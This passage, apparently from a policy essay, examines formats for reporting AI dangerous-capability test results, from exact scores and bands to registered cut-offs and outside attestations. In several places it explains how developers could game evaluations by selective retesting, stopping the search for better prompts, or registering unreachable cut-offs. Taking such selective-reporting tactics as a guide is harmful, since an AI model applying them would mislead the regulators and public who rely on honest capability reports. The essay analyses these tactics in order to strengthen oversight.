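It can do this without falsifying anything. Testers can stop looking for better prompts once a model is safely below the cut-off, or keep looking for flaws in the test while it is above. They can also test again. On the 48-question test with a cut-off at 60%, a model with a true rate of 65% has a 21% chance of scoring below the cut-off by luck. If the company tests five slightly different versions and reports on the one with the lowest score, that chance rises to 69%, assuming the results vary independently. The increase would be smaller if all five versions took the same questions. Charnock and colleagues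 argue that stable access for outside testers makes such selection harder, because others can repeat the test on the same model.

Publishing the score reduces the reward for such behaviour, since readers will treat 59% and 61% as almost the same result. It doesn't remove the reward, because stronger safeguards still become necessary at the cut-off. Scores also let outsiders look for patterns that a list of "below" verdicts would hide. If a company's models kept scoring between 57% and 59% on tests with a cut-off at 60%, readers would have reason to ask how it had run the tests.

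A company can also have an incentive to place a borderline model above the threshold. This precaution spares it the embarrassment of having missed a danger and may attract customers who want a powerful model for cyber defence. The company loses little if its safeguards are already running. Its "above" verdict can therefore come from a lower score than the "below" verdict of a company that would have to delay its launch if it reported "above".

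## Reporting formats between a bare verdict and a full score

A developer that doesn't want to publish an exact score or only a bare verdict can compare the model with human experts, use narrower bands, state the distance to the cut-off, publish the score later, or let an outside body see the details and vouch for them. Some of these formats reveal more than they appear to.

### Scores relative to experts

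In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives trends from two years of tests on more than 30 models without naming any of them. The institute wanted to show general progress, not compare particular models or developers. For biology and chemistry, the report gives scores relative to a baseline of people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% on the biology questions, and the best models exceeded that baseline by up to 60%.

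The institute also writes this result as "+0.6 relative", which could mean 60 percentage points above the experts, or 98%. Another of its tests rules that reading out. Experts scored 44% on questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, and the best models did almost 90% better. Ninety points above 44% would be more than 100%, so the relative score must be a ratio, with experts at 1.0. The best models therefore scored about 1.6 × 38%, or 61%, on the biology questions. (In a summary chart of laboratory protocols, the institute seems to have put the experts at zero instead, so readers need to check the axis.)

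The rescaling hides almost nothing because the institute printed the 38%. Models from 2022 were at about 0.6, or 23%, so readers can work out that the best score rose by roughly 38 points in three years. A verdict of "better than experts" would have stayed the same from early 2024 onwards. The institute withheld the models' names and the details of its high-risk tasks, but it plotted each model by release date, so readers could probably identify some models from a list of launch dates.

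A ratio is easier to interpret than a bare 61%, but it can mislead when someone compares two tests. On one of the institute's image-based bacteriology tests, experts scored 64%, so a model that got everything right would have a ratio of only 1.56 and would look less impressive than the biology models that scored 61%. The ratio also depends on which experts took part. If the experts compared with the biology models had averaged 35% or 41% instead of 38%, the models' ratio would have been 1.74 or 1.49.

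A ratio reported without its baseline leaves out much more. The institute found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used an AI model rather than just the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It didn't report either group's success rate, so the model might have raised the rate from 1% to 4.5%, or from 50% to 82%. Someone trying to estimate how many more people could do the work needs to know which.

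Testers can also compare a model with earlier models. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Readers learn that open models are catching up, without seeing a score or a task. They don't learn how capable either group is, and the gap may have shrunk because closed models were improving more slowly. The gap also depends on the test. In December 2025 the institute put it at four months on a general index and eight on METR's longer tasks.

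The trends report does not name the models it covers, but government testers do not always withhold names. US AISI (2024) included a section of biology results in its report on OpenAI's o1.

### How wide a band should be

A band should be wide enough that luck rarely moves a model into a different band, and narrow enough that a real improvement usually does. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), illustrates the effect of luck with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

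Suppose a company uses a 100-question test on which each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The table shows how often its next model would land in a higher band than the last one, assuming that the errors in the two scores are independent and that the models could fall anywhere within a band.

| Width of each band | New model is no better | New model is 15 points better |
|---|---|---|
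| 5 points | 36% | 96% |
| 10 points | 26% | 90% |
| 20 points | 14% | 70% |
| 40 points | 7% | 38% |

With 5-point bands, more than a third of models that hadn't improved would appear to have improved, while with 40-point bands most 15-point gains would go unnoticed. Twenty-point bands are a tolerable compromise, but the company would do better to lengthen the test. With 1,000 questions and 10-point bands, a 15-point gain would almost always show, and a model that hadn't improved would move up a band only 9% of the time.

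The company also has to fix the edges of the bands before it tests the model. If it centres the band on the result and publishes "51% to 65%" for Larch, anyone can work out that Larch scored 58%. A fixed band of 40% to 60% hides the score, but readers can't see that Larch is close to the top of the band. The company could warn them that there is roughly a one-in-four chance that Larch's true rate is above 60%, but making a band more informative also makes the score easier to work out. A reader who knew that the test had 200 questions could use the warning to calculate a score of about 58%.

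### The distance to the cut-off

A company can publish a model's margin without the score or the cut-off. For Larch it would write "2 points below our cut-off, give or take 7". Readers would learn that the verdict was close, but not whether the score was 58% or 78%. Google gave a margin in words when it placed Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" an alert threshold.

The company has to publish the uncertainty too, because a model measured 12 points below the cut-off may already have crossed it if the standard error is 10 points.

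A series of margins also shows a trend. If three successive models are 30, 22 and 14 points below the cut-off, readers can expect the next to be about 6 below and the one after that to cross. But if the company raised the cut-off by 10 points before testing the third model, the margins would be 30, 22 and 24, and the third model would seem less dangerous than the second despite scoring 8 points higher. The company can prevent this confusion by announcing how far it moved the cut-off, without saying where the cut-off is.

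This format can't give the distance to a capability threshold defined in words, so even a precise margin on one test may be a poor measure of how close a model is to real danger.

### Cut-offs registered in advance

Researchers in the social sciences often register their plans before they collect data, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the result they want. McCaslin and colleagues propose the same for AI tests. A company that wants to keep its cut-off private can register it with an outside body before testing, along with the test version and scoring rule. When the company later publishes its verdict, the outside body confirms that the cut-off hasn't changed.

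Registering a cut-off with an outside body before testing stops a company from raising it after seeing a score it dislikes. On its own, registration doesn't show how far a model scored from the cut-off, and it shows progress over time only through the dates on which models cross. A company can also get around it by registering a cut-off that no current model would reach, or by testing early versions of a model during training and registering the cut-off once it has a good idea of the final score. It can also register cut-offs for ten tests and discuss only the six that went well, unless the outside body publishes the full list.

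Registration seems rare so far. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to the registered plan, and in May 2026 that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Most of the database's contents come from existing public records, so some plans may exist that nobody linked to.

### Making gaps visible

*Evaluation Cards* is mainly meant to show readers what a published result leaves out. Its software has collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and other sources. Each card shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether different reporters got similar scores. The cards give no grades or pass marks. They flag missing information in plain language for non-specialists, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

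A developer could use the same layout for a dangerous-capability test and leave the score blank. Readers would still see that the test took place, how many questions it had and who ran it. The software only collects published information, so it can't reveal a test that the developer never mentions.

The database also shows why an exact score may be less reliable than its decimal places suggest. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance or different settings, since the software applies the same 5% limit to every test. Developers could help by publishing their settings. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields needed to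 repeat the test, while the outsiders had filled in about 17%.

### Publishing the score later

The AI Security Institute's trends report was in effect a delayed release, since the institute had previously shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). The charts cover models released between 2022 and October 2025, and the institute plans regular editions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and better public understanding as reasons for publishing.

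Delaying publication helps when information soon becomes less sensitive. A model's score is less useful to a rival, or to a criminal choosing between models, once a newer model has overtaken it. But a test question about making a weapon stays dangerous, so a delay doesn't make it safe to publish.

The drawback is that the published figures are out of date. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in its December report, a figure published six months late has to be multiplied by 1.7 to give the current one. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it has to be multiplied by 2.4. Anyone who used the old figure to decide how quickly to strengthen their defences would move too slowly.

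A company can reduce this problem by publishing a verdict at launch and the score on a fixed date, say six months later. The public would get the warning immediately and could later check whether the verdict was reasonable. The company has to announce the date before it knows the result, or it could keep postponing the release of embarrassing scores.

### Restricted reports and attestation

A company can also give the full results to a few trusted readers, as signatories of the EU code do when they report to the AI Office. ISED recommends something similar for evaluators, who could send a description of how they got past a model's safeguards to the developer or to a government institute in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

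ISED lists three things to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, insights from attacks on a model that could help criminals, and test questions that could end up in training data. All three concern how testers carry out a test. ISED's default is to be as open as possible, and it wants almost every published evaluation to include a confidence interval, which would make little sense if the score were secret.

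Because the public can't read a restricted report, McCaslin and colleagues want the trusted reader to make a public statement, called an attestation. A developer that leaves sensitive details out of its model report would give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

The value of an attestation depends on what the outside body did. If an institute writes only that it has seen Larch's results, readers learn that the results exist. They can also tell that the verdict follows from the company's own rule if the institute confirms that Larch's score was below a cut-off registered in March. They could trust the score itself only if the institute had repeated the test and got a similar result. Even then, the company might have withheld a different test that went badly, so the institute should also say whether it saw a complete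 list of tests.

The body making the attestation should also state how much access it had to the model. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that it could use to report this. At the first, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output, and they get very little information about it. At the second, they get substantial information and can see some of what happens inside the model. At the third, they get comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, and can train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the first level might be enough for a minor update and the third for a model with a very large jump in ability. An attestation from a body with first-level access would be weak evidence that a model lacked a hidden ability.

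Companies accept outside checks in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims, though only "where appropriate".

SecureBio, which has tested several models for biological risks before release, has published rules for such tests. They build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that SecureBio helped write. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluators, including enough technical access to assess what they are testing. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters and publicly discloses when its access was inadequate. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never accepts funding that depends on the result.

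SecureBio's redaction rules address the risk that a company will use secrecy to hide bad results. Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, which is more than California's law requires of a developer. Readers still won't know whether the missing material would make the model look more or less dangerous, and a company that dislikes these rules can hire an evaluator with weaker ones.

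SecureBio reports results as overall statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do well on them. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it therefore generally treats an overall score on a biology test as safe to publish.

### What an international scientific panel could publish

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments and the public. It relies on published research and company documents and does no model testing of its own. When a company reports that it "cannot rule out" a capability, the report can repeat and attribute the statement but cannot recalculate the result behind it. Much the same is true of an exact score, unless someone else has repeated the test. The report's expert panel doesn't solve this problem. According to the *Second Key Update* (2025), the panel's members,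 who represent 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, "provided technical feedback only".

A panel with confidential access to companies' results could do more. Suppose five companies give their best models the same 100-question virology test, on which experts score 40%. The models score 44%, 52%, 58%, 63% and 71%, and the panel has agreed on a cut-off of 60%. It could publish any of the following without revealing a question or, at first, a company's name.

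| Format | What the panel could write | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to experts | The models score 1.1 to 1.8 times as high as experts | How the other three are spread between the extremes |
| 20-point bands | Three models are between 40% and 60%, two between 60% and 80% | Whether any model is close to an edge |
| Margin | The nearest model below the cut-off is 2 points below it, give or take 10 | How strong the models above it are |
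| Registered cut-off | Two of the five reached the cut-off we registered in January | How far any model is from it |
| Delayed release | All five scores, with names, after a year | How good the current models are |
| Restricted report | Governments have received the full results | Everything in them |
| Attestation | Each company's published verdict follows from its own cut-off | Whether those cut-offs are sensible |

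The first four would give readers information that company verdicts can't, because the panel would apply one test and one baseline to every company. But companies often use different versions of a test, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Virology Capabilities Test, so the panel would have to persuade them to agree on one version or have an institute run it for all of them. If the panel only put their existing results on a scale relative to experts, a company could look better or worse than its rivals just because its test was easier.

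Anonymity would also be easy to lose with so few companies. If all five models were between 60% and 80%, the panel would reveal every company's band by publishing the count. An attestation that only four of the five verdicts followed from the companies' own rules would cast suspicion on all five companies until the panel named the one whose verdict did not.
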